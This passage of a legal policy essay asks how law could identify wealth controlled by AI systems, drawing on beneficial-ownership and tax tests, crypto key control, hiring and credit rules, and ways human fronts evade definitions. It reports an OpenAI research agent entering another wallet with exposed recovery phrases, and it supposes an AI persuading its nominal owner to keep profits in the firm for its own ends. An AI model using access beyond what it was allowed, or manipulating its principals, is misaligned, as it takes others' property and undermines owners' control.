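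*Helvering v. Clifford* (1940) applied similar reasoning to a man who could not cancel his trust at will. Clifford declared himself trustee of some of his own securities for five years. His wife would receive the income, and the securities would return to him at the end. Until then he decided what to buy and sell. The Supreme Court held that he was still the owner for tax purposes because of the combination of the short term, the family relationship and his control of the investments.

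The United States government can also collect a tax debt from property that the debtor has put in a nominee's name. Courts commonly ask whether the nominee paid a fair price, whether the debtor made the transfer because he expected a lawsuit or a debt, and whether the two are close. They also ask whether the transfer was publicly recorded, and whether the debtor kept possession of the property and continued to benefit from it. If a man who owes tax sells his house to his sister for a dollar and keeps living there, most of the answers will suggest that he is still the real owner.

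This approach suits the owners in C and D. Both can command the money and do enjoy it, so it doesn't matter how many proposals they read. An owner with good reasons to trust her software doesn't have to prove that she supervises it.

The tests fit Version E less well. If a court would let the owner break her promise not to intervene, she could take the profits at any time. Under *Corliss*, that might be enough to treat the income as hers even if she never touched it. This makes sense for a tax, because somebody should pay it, but a law against AI wealth that used the same test would classify the firm as human-controlled. The nominee factors are better at showing that she is not the real owner, particularly if she paid nothing for her shares. However, they are meant to identify the person who supplied the property, and there may be no such person if the firm grew out of the AI's own trading.

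### Adding benefit to the definition of beneficial owner

The Tax Justice Network wants to add benefit to the usual tests of ownership and control, so that a beneficial owner would include any human who in some way benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially. It cites Colombia as a country that already considers benefits, such as the right to receive dividends. It argues that people who create AI-controlled companies will probably still want the money, so investigators can find them by following it.

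Registration would require more than a passport, and officials might also need details of the company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. The Tax Justice Network also suggests making a person who qualifies because they benefit from the company liable for harm it causes, which would weaken the usual protection of limited liability.

The proposal works in versions C and D, where the profit goes to the owner. It also works in the most likely form of version E, where the AI sends the profit to a man who set up the arrangement and hid behind the woman who signs. His name would be in the bank records even if it never appears in the minutes.

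The result is less clear when the signer's fee is the only money that reaches a human through the arrangement. Suppose the firm makes $200,000 a year after paying her $5,000. She benefits "in some way", so a literal reading makes her the beneficial owner. That would give claimants somebody to sue, and might make people demand a much larger fee to act as a front. But the register would show a human beneficial owner for a firm whose money no human controls. The same reading would also make the warehouse's landlord and the firm's cleaner beneficial owners.

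A narrower definition could count only people who share in the profit. That would exclude the landlord and the cleaner, but also the signer, leaving nobody to register as the beneficial owner. The AI could leave the $200,000 in the bank or spend it on computing power and more stock. The company selling the computing power would receive some of the money, but only as payment for a service, at the same price any other customer would pay.

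### Could a missing beneficiary be the sign?

Perhaps a regulator should treat that gap as evidence. A profitable company from which no human gains is unusual, so an official who finds one would have good reason to ask whether a person or an AI system is running it.

But charities have no owner who takes the profit either, and an animal sanctuary may not have any human beneficiaries. People chose the charity's purpose, though, and a regulator or court can make the trustees keep to it. A legislature could therefore look for companies that have neither a human beneficiary nor a purpose that humans can enforce. It would need to check what the company spent its money on, because an AI-run firm could write a charitable purpose into its constitution.

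Purpose trusts, which hold property for a purpose and not for any particular person, are harder to exclude. English law allows few of them outside charity, partly because there is usually nobody who could ask a court to enforce them. Several offshore jurisdictions allow more, but require someone to act as enforcer. Banks and other businesses use such trusts to hold the shares of special-purpose companies, so that no business in the deal has to own those shares. A rule that treated the lack of a human beneficiary as proof of AI control would count many of these companies as AI-controlled.

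Firms that retain their earnings are the biggest problem for these tests, because there are so many of them. A growing wholesaler may pay no dividends for ten years and spend all its profit on warehouses. Its owner still benefits, because her shares become more valuable and she can sell them. American law imposes an extra tax on some companies that try to spare their shareholders tax by keeping more profit than the business reasonably needs. That standard would be little use against an AI that keeps expanding the business, because it could justify each new warehouse as a business need.

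Suppose versions D and E have each retained $2 million. Their accounts could be identical, and in both the money belongs on paper to a company whose only shareholder is human. The owner in D could pay herself a dividend. To find out whether the owner in E could do the same, an inspector might ask her to move some of the money to her own account without the AI's help. Whoever designed the arrangement could prepare for this by letting her withdraw small amounts, but letting her withdraw all $2 million would be much riskier because she might keep it.

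## Who controls an asset when an AI system holds the key?

The retained profits in versions D and E of the test firm are hard to tell apart because a company holds the money. Digital assets look simpler, because whoever can use a secret key can move them.

Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies are entries on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain. Judge Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that a crypto wallet has an address, which identifies the account, and a private key, which works like a password. Anyone who has both can control an ordinary wallet on Ethereum, a large blockchain. The network does not check who uses the key, so an owner, a thief and a computer program can all send the money the same way.

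Being able to move an asset does not make someone its owner. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds*, reports that an OpenAI research model got into another wallet using publicly exposed recovery phrases, which are lists of words that restore a wallet's keys.

People can also share the power to move an asset. Some wallets have several keys and require a set number of them, such as two out of three, for each payment. A couple might keep one key each and leave the third with a solicitor. Neither partner could empty the wallet alone, but if one of them lost a key, they could still use the solicitor's key to move the money.

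### Wallets for AI agents

An AI agent can spend money without having the key. ITC.ua's *Trust Wallet інтегрує у криптовалютний гаманець ШІ-агентів* describes several products that work this way. Coinbase's Payments MCP, released in October 2025, lets agents such as Claude and Gemini make payments from a crypto wallet. MetaMask's product lets an agent trade within limits. The agents cannot get the recovery phrase, export the private keys or change the settings unless the user directly authorises it. This resembles version C, where the AI acts alone within the owner's limits.

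The start-up Foundation sells a separate device on which a person must approve an agent's high-stakes actions. Its chief executive, Zach Herbert, argues in Biometric Update's *Foundation pushes beyond Bitcoin into identity, AI authorization with $6.4M raise* that the computer running the agent cannot establish who authorised an action. Herbert has a commercial interest in this claim, but he is right that an agent with full control of a computer might fake an approval on it. However, the device shows only that somebody pressed a button, so the owner in version D could use it and still approve everything unread.

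### Control under the Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model set of rules for business transactions that American states enact, with some variations. Its section 12-105 defines control of a "controllable electronic record", a category that includes bitcoin. Under New York's text, in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a person has control if the record, or the system that holds it, gives her:

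- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the asset
- the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit, and to transfer control to someone else
- a ready way to identify herself as the holder of these powers.

IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) gives the power to spend a bitcoin as an example of the benefit. Software that can spend a bitcoin has that benefit even if it has no use for money, so it could pass this test although it would fail the accountants' test of control.

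The holder can meet the identification requirement with a name, a number, an office or just a cryptographic key, so a holder identified only by a key could be a person or a program.

"Exclusive" has an unusual meaning here. A person's power can be exclusive even if she shares it, or if the system limits what she can do with the asset. But it is not exclusive if she needs another person's participation and that person does not need hers. For example, if a box has two locks and two people each hold the key to one, both control the box. If one person holds both keys and the other holds a copy of one, only the first controls it.

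The section applies only to persons. The table shows the likely results if a legislature extended it to software.

| Arrangement | Can she move the asset without the AI? | Can the AI move it without her? | Who has control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the key and the AI has a spending limit | Yes | Up to the limit | She does |
| She and the AI must both sign | No | No | Both |
| Two of three keys must sign, and the AI has two | No | Yes | The AI |
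| She and the AI have copies of the same key | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Only the AI can reach the key | No | Yes | The AI |

A spending limit protects her only if she checks the wallet occasionally. An AI that can spend $500 a day from a wallet with $10,000 in it could empty the wallet in 20 days. She would still have control under the section, because she could stop the AI on any of those days.

The two-signature wallet is a bigger problem. Suppose the owner in version E, who signs for a fixed fee, has one key and the AI has the other. She cannot take the money for herself, because the AI would refuse to sign. She still counts as having control, and under present law she may be the only one who does, because a court could treat the AI's signature as a limit built into the system. Someone could therefore use this arrangement to make a human the front for an AI that shares control of the wallet.

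In a variant of this arrangement, the person who transferred the asset to her keeps a key that she needs. Under one rule in the section, her power is then not exclusive, so a man who puts his own bitcoin in her wallet and keeps the second key has not given her control. The rule would not apply if the AI had earned the bitcoin by selling kettles, because the customers kept no keys.

Copies of a key are hard to detect, so a keyholder cannot prove that nobody else has hers. The section does not require her to, because it presumes that her powers are exclusive. That presumption suits a lender who accepts bitcoin as security and wants to know whether the borrower can hand it over. But an investigator trying to find out whether an AI also controls the bitcoin would need to know about any copies.

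The section also allows one person to have control through another, as when a company holds bitcoin for its customers and acknowledges that it does so on their behalf. But it does not require anyone to acknowledge this, so a person acting as a front for an AI system could stay silent without breaking this rule.

### A key that no person can reach

The last row of the table is technically possible. Nous Research, an AI developer, says it ran an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that protects its contents from outside interference. The software generates the key to the agent's wallet inside the sealed area and never sends it out. Nous Research says its developers never had access to the agent's credentials. Anyone can download the code and check that it matches a fingerprint of the software on the chip.

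Under the present section 12-105, apparently nobody controls a wallet whose key only an AI system holds, because no person can move the money and software is not a person. If a legislature treated the lack of a controller as a sign of AI control, it would also count every wallet whose owner had lost the key.

The developers might still be able to get the money without the key by telling the agent to pay them. If it usually obeys, they have most of what the key would give them. The public code would show whether the agent has a built-in command for this, but not how easily someone could persuade it to pay.

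Whoever runs the machine can presumably switch it off, too, but that would strand the money instead of recovering it.

### Can anyone own what nobody controls?

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only through a legal claim. Digital assets have long been hard to fit into this scheme, as Yang (2025) describes in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which came into force on 2 December 2025, provides that a thing can be property even if it is neither kind.

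The Act does not define control, although control affects whether something is property. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) lists exclusive control among the characteristics that English law has used to identify property. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025) notes that the Act closely follows the recommendations of the Commission, the official law reform body. In 2023 the Commission had also recommended a panel of experts to give non-binding guidance on control. Shakespeare Martineau's *Property Digital Assets Act 2025 explained* reports that Solène Rowan, the commissioner responsible, expects the courts to develop the law. The Act should make it easier for a person whose bitcoin an AI has taken to claim it as her property, but it does not settle whether software can have exclusive control of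 anything.

In *Van Loon*, decided in November 2024, the United States Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dealt with software that nobody could control. The software runs Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays a fixed sum into a shared pool and receives a password to withdraw the same sum later to a different wallet. If enough people use the pool, onlookers cannot match the withdrawals to the deposits. Programs called smart contracts do all of this without human help. The developers could originally change these programs, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

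In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money, and six users sued. The sanctions law let the government block property in which a foreign person had an interest, and the court held that property must be something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some power over a thing, including the power to exclude others. Nobody could change the pool contracts, remove them or keep anyone from using them, so nobody could own them. Willett rejected a lower court's comparison of the contracts to a vending machine because a vending machine's owner can unplug it.

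The decision is narrow. It interprets a 1977 law, which the court invited Congress to update, and it does not cover smart contracts that somebody can still change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many similar projects keep some control over their services, so the reasoning would probably not apply to them. Still, the decision gives developers who want to protect their software from sanctions a reason to surrender control completely.

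A law that ordered officials to seize an AI system as property could face the same objection if nobody could change or stop the system. The objection would not apply to the AI's money, since people can own bitcoin even if they cannot own the program that moves it. But a court order cannot make an unstoppable program release the money. Willett noted that the sanctions had not blocked the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. Officials would probably have to act against the people and companies that deal with the program, such as the exchanges that turn its cryptocurrency into dollars.

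Few AI agents today are likely to be as hard to stop as Tornado Cash, whose contracts run on the whole Ethereum network. A large AI model needs particular servers, which somebody owns and can disconnect.

### Who could spend Truth Terminal's money?

Some people consider the chatbot Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist, built it on the open-source model Llama and let it post on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. An anonymous programmer then created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) in response to its posts, and supporters sent some to the bot. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* puts the peak value of the bot's tokens at $66 million, though selling that many at once would probably have pushed the price down.

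The bot had no access to most of this fortune. According to MDZ, an Argentine news site, the bot first gave Andreessen a made-up bitcoin address. Ayrey then created a real wallet and gave the bot's system access to it. He later created a second wallet for the GOAT tokens, but did not give the bot access to that one. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a less reliable source, reports instead that withdrawals from the bitcoin wallet needed the approval of both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council. Both accounts could be true if the bot could request payments but not make them.

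The bot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000. In his interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey said that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf and that he chooses between different versions of its output. So the bot was influencing Ayrey while he decided what it would say, and it is hard to say that either of them was in charge. Under Section 12-105, the question would not need an answer, because Ayrey had power over the GOAT wallet and the bot did not.

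IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says the law treated the tokens as Ayrey's personal property. For legal and tax reasons, it says, he set up a foundation to manage the wallets and the bot's intellectual property. In January 2025, some of the foundation's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, were sold to a private buyer, and the proceeds could be used to buy more GOAT. MDZ's undated article, apparently the most recent of these accounts, calls the foundation Truth Collective and says it still manages the assets because no legal system lets the bot do so itself.

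People also kept creating tokens and sending them to the bot, hoping it would mention the tokens. A blockchain lets anyone send assets to a wallet without the recipient's consent, so an AI's holdings can grow without any decision by the AI or its human operator. A rule against AI systems acquiring assets would have to deal with unwanted gifts.

Humans may also exaggerate how much an AI controls. In April 2026 a law firm brought a class action against Shaw Walters and his company, Eliza Labs, over a crypto project that had presented itself as an investment fund run by an independent AI. Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès* (2026) reports the allegation that Walters and other insiders controlled the fund themselves. Walters called the claim ridiculous but settled it with the project's remaining money, so no court decided who was right. Evidence of who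 held the keys would have shown who could spend the fund's money, but not whose investment ideas the keyholders followed.

### Is a key a cleaner test than a company?

A test based on keys shows more clearly who can move an asset. An inspector could switch off the AI and ask the owner to send everything to a new wallet with a new key. The owner would fail if the AI also had to sign, or if the only key were in a sealed chip. If the transfer succeeded, any copy of the old key held by the AI would no longer control the assets. This test takes minutes, whereas a court trying to find out who runs a company may have to read years of letters and meeting records.

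The test also doesn't show who decides where the money goes. Suppose the owners in D and E each have the only key to a wallet and send payments wherever the AI suggests. Both can move all the money, and both have control under section 12-105. The blockchain would record every payment, but not that the owner in E was following instructions for a fee.

Most of the test firm's wealth has no cryptographic key. Its kettles are in a warehouse and its cash may be in a bank, which takes instructions from whoever is authorised on the account. For those assets, an inspector would still have to ask who runs the company.

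Even for bitcoin, the owner in E could pass the inspection and give the AI the new key that evening. She could also keep the only key herself and go on doing what the AI tells her. Whoever set up the arrangement would then have to trust her not to take the money. Trusting a stranger with it is a real risk, but the risk may be small with a relative or a committed supporter of the AI.

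## How easily could a human front get round a definition?

A human front, who holds title while an AI makes the decisions, can lie about the arrangement or organise it so that the legal definition does not cover it. Two existing laws provide useful evidence about the second method, because whether they apply depends on how much of a decision a machine makes. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software, and Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers automated decisions about individuals. Their drafters also had to separate software that helps a person decide from software that decides, although neither law deals with wealth.

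### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex and race. It must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law applies only if a tool is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

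Those words could cover almost any software that ranks CVs, but the city agency that enforces the law narrowed them. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the definition only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output, and considers nothing else
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
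- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from somewhere else, such as a manager's judgment.

Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that a draft of the rule defined the tools too narrowly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the public comments which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

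An employer can easily plan around the part about weight. If a software score counts for 40 per cent of a hiring decision, an interview for 30 per cent and references for 30 per cent, the law applies because the score has the most weight. If each counts for a third, the law no longer applies. But if nearly every candidate interviews well and has good references, the score will still determine who gets the job.

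The rule would work fairly well on the test firm if whoever applied it knew the facts. In version D, the owner approves every proposal unread, so she relies solely on the AI's output even though she clicks to approve each one. In version B, she thinks about the proposals and refuses some, so she is outside the rule if her own judgment counts for at least as much as the AI's. But the owner in D could keep a note on file saying that she weighs every proposal against her own knowledge of the market. Her firm would then look like B until somebody checked whether the note was true.

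### Why a missing audit proves so little

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for signs that employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

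The other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way that the rule does not cover. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere the students did not look. Less innocently, it might never have heard of the law, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have decided not to publish its audit. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers. The 18 audits would be a compliance rate of 90 per cent if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, and 6 per cent if 300 did.

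When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, which is a valid way to comply. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is one of several criteria but outweighs the rest.

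Some employers also seem to have stayed silent on purpose. Auditors told another group of researchers that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. Publishing a bad result could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost the employer far more than the city's fines.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, with similar results. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report says that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track job applications. The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive, because software that only stores applications is not covered.

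Fisher Phillips, an American law firm, points out that employers can properly treat themselves as outside a law on bias in hiring tools if human managers have the predominant role in their decisions. Bills in the state legislature would close what the firm calls a loophole. It is a loophole because a biased tool can still affect who gets hired, even if managers have the predominant role. If employers responded to a law about AI control by giving managers that role, this could be exactly what lawmakers wanted, provided that the managers really took the decisions back. But an outsider couldn't tell whether an employer had changed how it makes decisions or only how it describes them.

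### What the regulator did not look for

A regulator can demand records that a student or a job applicant will never see. But DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the city's enforcement "ineffective" during the law's first two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

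The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. We learn little about evasion from this difference, because a company that wrongly claimed to be outside the law would not have been in the group. As Timko and Schmidt explain, all 32 companies had already published audits, and the problems concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors.

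The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had received very few complaints, but it declined to research why or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's staff thought it had the power and rarely used it. The department agreed to adopt most of the other recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

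The low number of complaints is unsurprising. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the system often relies on employers to identify themselves, and that a rejected applicant usually has no idea what software the employer used. A law on AI control would probably attract even fewer complaints, because a rejected applicant at least has a reason to be suspicious, while suppliers have no reason to care who runs the firm if the AI in version E pays them on time.

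### A credit score and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the decision.

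A company could try to avoid Article 22 by putting a clerk between the software and the customer. Even if the clerk approves whatever the software recommends, the company can say that a human was involved, so the decision was not "solely" automated. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the "solely" qualification as a long-standing concern.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of the problem in a case about a woman known as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay their debts. It told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

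If SCHUFA was right that it had not made the decision, it did not have to explain it, and OQ could not get a full explanation from the lender either, because the lender had not calculated the score. A human front creates much the same gap, because the person who signs cannot explain the firm's decisions, and the software that could explain them is not officially the decision-maker.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU treated a credit score itself as a decision. A computer had produced the score without human help, so it met Article 22's requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the lender "draws strongly" on such scores. The referring German court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU added that counting only the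 lender's final act as a decision would create a risk of people circumventing Article 22.

"Draws strongly" describes how much the lender depends on the score, not how carefully a clerk reads a file. A lender therefore can't take the score outside Article 22 just by having a clerk sign the refusal. The same idea would be useful in a law on AI control, because a court could then treat an AI's proposal as the decision if the firm nearly always does what the AI proposes, even when a person clicks to approve it.

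But the judgment depends heavily on its facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of the court's finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not say whether it would still count if a bank overrode one low score in five. The court also stressed that three parties were involved and that the score passed from one company to another. The argument is less clear when a bank calculates its own scores and has its own clerk approve them. That situation is closer to the test firm, whose owner uses the software in her own business.

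Britain kept the EU regulation after leaving the EU, and has since addressed the clerk's case more directly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. That wording would suit versions D and E, where the owner considers nothing, although judges will have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

Connecticut has gone further in a law on hiring tools that takes effect in October 2027. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. An employer could not avoid the law by giving the tool's score the same weight as an interview. But the same wording, applied to companies, would probably cover the owner in B, who follows most of the AI's advice, and perhaps even the owner in A, who makes every decision herself but works from the AI's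 drafts.

### What an approval rate can show

A legislature that followed *SCHUFA* would want to know how often a firm does what its AI proposes. That rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose three of every 100 proposals are bad. An owner with perfect judgment who reads them all will approve 97, while one who approves everything unread will approve 100. But an owner who knew inspectors were checking the rate could read nothing, refuse three proposals at random, and have the same approval rate as the owner with perfect judgment.

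A court should therefore look at which proposals the owner refused, as well as how many. She was paying attention if she cancelled an order for 4,000 kettles in the week her warehouse flooded, but probably not if she approved, without asking why, a plan to sell her whole stock at half its cost. An inspector could also put an obviously bad proposal among the real ones and see whether she stopped it.

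That would be a decent test of whether a human reviews the AI's work, but it would not show that the human is a front, because the owner in D would fail it just as badly as the owner in E. An honest owner who read every word might also fail if the flaw was too technical for her to notice.

### Five ways round a definition

The hiring and credit cases mostly concern token approval, but a human front could try to get round a definition in other ways. The table shows how five of these would fare under the tests in company and tax law, assuming lawmakers had extended those tests to software.

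| Way round | What happens | Tests it could defeat | Tests that might still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token approval | The owner approves everything unread | "Final" authority in Missouri's SB 1012; *Wood v Holden*, if signing is deciding | *Laerstate*; *Deverell* |
| Adviser label | Everyone calls the AI's instructions advice | The shadow director rules, through their exception for professional advice | The FCC's six questions; *Laerstate*, if the owner does not consider the advice |
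| Divided holdings | Several fronts each hold a small stake | The 25 per cent lines in banking law and the British register | Tests of actual influence |
| Permissive jurisdiction | The front registers the company in a country with lax rules | Bans and registers that cover only local companies; possibly central management and control | Rules that apply to local assets and residents |
| Sincere owner | She considers every proposal and always agrees | *Laerstate*; the FCC's test for leases; IFRS 10; the power of recall | *Deverell* |

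A person who called his instructions advice would probably not escape the definition in British courts, since *Deverell* covers advice that directors habitually follow. The CJEU took a similar approach when SCHUFA said that it only supplied information, and looked at what SCHUFA's customers did with the information. But the statutory exception for professional advice could still protect some fronts. Suppose the AI's proposals go to a qualified business consultant, who sends them to the firm on her own letterhead. The firm's director can then say that she is following her consultant's advice, as many directors do. The consultant is acting as the front, although she owns no shares and holds no office.

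**Divided holdings.** If five people each hold 20 per cent of the test firm, none of them crosses a 25 per cent line. The British register might then list nobody, unless one of the five, or somebody else, had significant influence over the firm in some other way. A law could add together the shares of people who follow the same instructions, but officials would first have to prove that they do. The rule would then depend on a difficult question of fact instead of one easily checked number. People could exploit any exemption for small firms in a similar way. If a law applied only to companies with more than $1 million, they could split $5 million equally among six companies, and all six would be exempt.

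In ACAMS Today, Knobel suggests that secrecy jurisdictions that need money might one day let AI agents form companies directly. He also notes that few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in the 2025 Financial Secrecy Index have public registers of beneficial owners, so a firm's trading partners might never find out that no human was behind it.

In *Bywater*, tax law's central management and control test stopped companies from relying on their foreign registration, but it would work less well on an AI. If a court found that no human made the decisions, it would have to decide where the software made them. The server's location would be a poor test because the firm could move to a server elsewhere in an afternoon. The court could instead use the home of the person who signs for the company, but that person could live abroad too.

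Knobel suggests that the human he would require in every company should live in the country where it is formed. He would also repeat the identity check whenever the company changed owners, so that an AI could not buy one that had already passed. Both rules protect only the countries that adopt them, so a legislature would do better to regulate what a foreign company needs in the legislature's own country, such as a warehouse, a bank account or a local representative.

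**The sincere owner** is a harder problem than any of these, because she isn't trying to get round anything. The owner of the test firm might read every proposal carefully, ask sensible questions and get good answers. Each January she might think about paying herself a dividend, only for the AI to persuade her that another warehouse would be a better investment. After ten years she would have approved every proposal and taken almost nothing out of a firm worth $2 million. Andy Ayrey's account of Truth Terminal, the chatbot that he said had persuaded him to act on its behalf, suggests that something like this can happen to an intelligent person who knows what he is dealing with.

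Under nearly every test, the human front counts as controlling the firm herself. She has enough information and considers the merits, so she makes her own decisions under *Laerstate*. She could dismiss the AI and take the money, and she would gain if the firm did well. Her firm would probably count as AI-controlled only under a test of habitual influence, such as *Deverell*.

It isn't clear that the law should cover her, because she can change her mind next January and people are free to take advice that makes them work harder and spend less. The case for covering her depends on whether the AI is giving her its honest view of what is good for her or keeping the money in the firm for its own purposes. None of the borrowed tests can settle that, because they examine her conduct, which is the same in both cases.

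### What a front has to fear

Defenders of a factual test can reply that most of these arrangements would be hard to keep secret. Somebody or something has to tell a front what to sign, and her fee has to reach her. Laerstate's lawyers left faxes that showed who was really giving the orders. DISH's power over SNR and Northstar, the companies that claimed a small-business discount, was written into their agreements. A family could do without written agreements, but a business that recruited hundreds of strangers as fronts would find that difficult.

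Questioning the signer also helps. The president of SJI, the passive majority partner in *La Star*, could not say who had worked out the venture's prices. A signer could prepare for an interview, but learning a whole business takes time, and a signer who understood it well enough to answer a day of questions would be much better placed to run it herself.

She might also take the money, since she has title to the shares, or report the arrangement in return for leniency. Dividing the company among several fronts makes this more likely. If each front independently has a 5 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one of five will talk is about 23 per cent. That gives whoever sets up the scheme a reason to use few fronts, which makes the 25 per cent line harder to avoid.

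The threat of jail can deter people from signing for an AI even if the authorities don't catch every front. Knobel would also like a licensed professional, such as a lawyer or an accountant, to confirm that a human is present when a company is formed, since that professional would be risking their career. If banks and accountants refused to deal with suspicious firms, an AI-run business would find it harder to grow even if no court ever ruled on who controlled it.

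The chance of being penalised matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose a signer earns $5,000 a year and risks a fine of $100,000. The fine outweighs the fee, on average, only if her chance of being caught in a year is above 5 per cent. If the firm makes $200,000 a year, it can afford to pay her $50,000, and the chance would then have to be above 50 per cent. Prison would deter many people who would risk a fine, but judges and juries would want strong proof before imposing it for signing papers too readily. New York's hiring law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, but they will not deter an employer who expects nobody to check.

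Tax authorities investigate who controls a company because they expect to collect money, though even they can spend years on a case and lose, as in *Wood v Holden*. A human front who pays the firm's taxes in full gives them no such reason to investigate. A law on AI control would need an agency with its own budget for finding fronts and the power to inspect a firm's records before anyone complains.

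These methods would work best against version E, where there is a fee to trace and the signer knows she has something to hide. They would do little about the sincere owner, who could truthfully say under oath that she had read every proposal and agreed with it.

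## How much of the ordinary economy would a broad definition catch?

A legislature worried about human fronts could write a definition broad enough to catch nearly all of them, such as "assets whose management is substantially determined by an AI system". This would cover version E of the test firm, where the owner signs for a fee, and probably also the sincere owner, who considers every proposal and always agrees. But it would also cover a great many other people, because software already heavily influences how businesses and savers manage what they own.

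### What the wording would reach

Much depends on what counts as an AI system. The wording of Colorado's 2024 AI law, like that of the EU's AI Act, covered only software that infers how to produce its output. That arguably leaves out programs that only carry out rules people have written. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) described Colorado's definition more broadly, as covering most machine-based systems whose outputs influence physical or virtual environments. On that description, even a program that reorders kettles whenever the stock falls below 200 might count as AI.

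Both kinds of software are at work in ordinary business:

| Activity | Software that follows fixed rules | Software that infers |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | Holds each share in proportion to its weight in a published index | None, in a plain index fund |
| Algorithmic trading | Splits an order to sell 100,000 shares into small sales over a day | Predicts prices from past data and decides what to buy |
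| Automated investment advice | Restores a saver's chosen mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds | Chooses the mix by studying how similar savers behaved |
| Pricing | Charges 1 per cent less than the cheapest rival | Estimates how many customers a higher price would lose |
| Lending | Refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year | Scores applicants by how similar borrowers behaved |
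| Purchasing | Reorders when stock falls below a set level | Forecasts next month's sales and orders to match |

A broad definition could cover index funds. If one company makes up 5 per cent of an index, a $1 billion fund that tracks the index holds about $50 million of that company's shares. Nobody at the fund decides whether the company is a good investment. If a law's definition of AI included any software whose outputs affect the world, a court could conclude that an AI system substantially determines how the fund manages its assets. The definition could then cover trillions of dollars held in index funds, much of it ordinary people's retirement savings, even though no AI system is accumulating that money.

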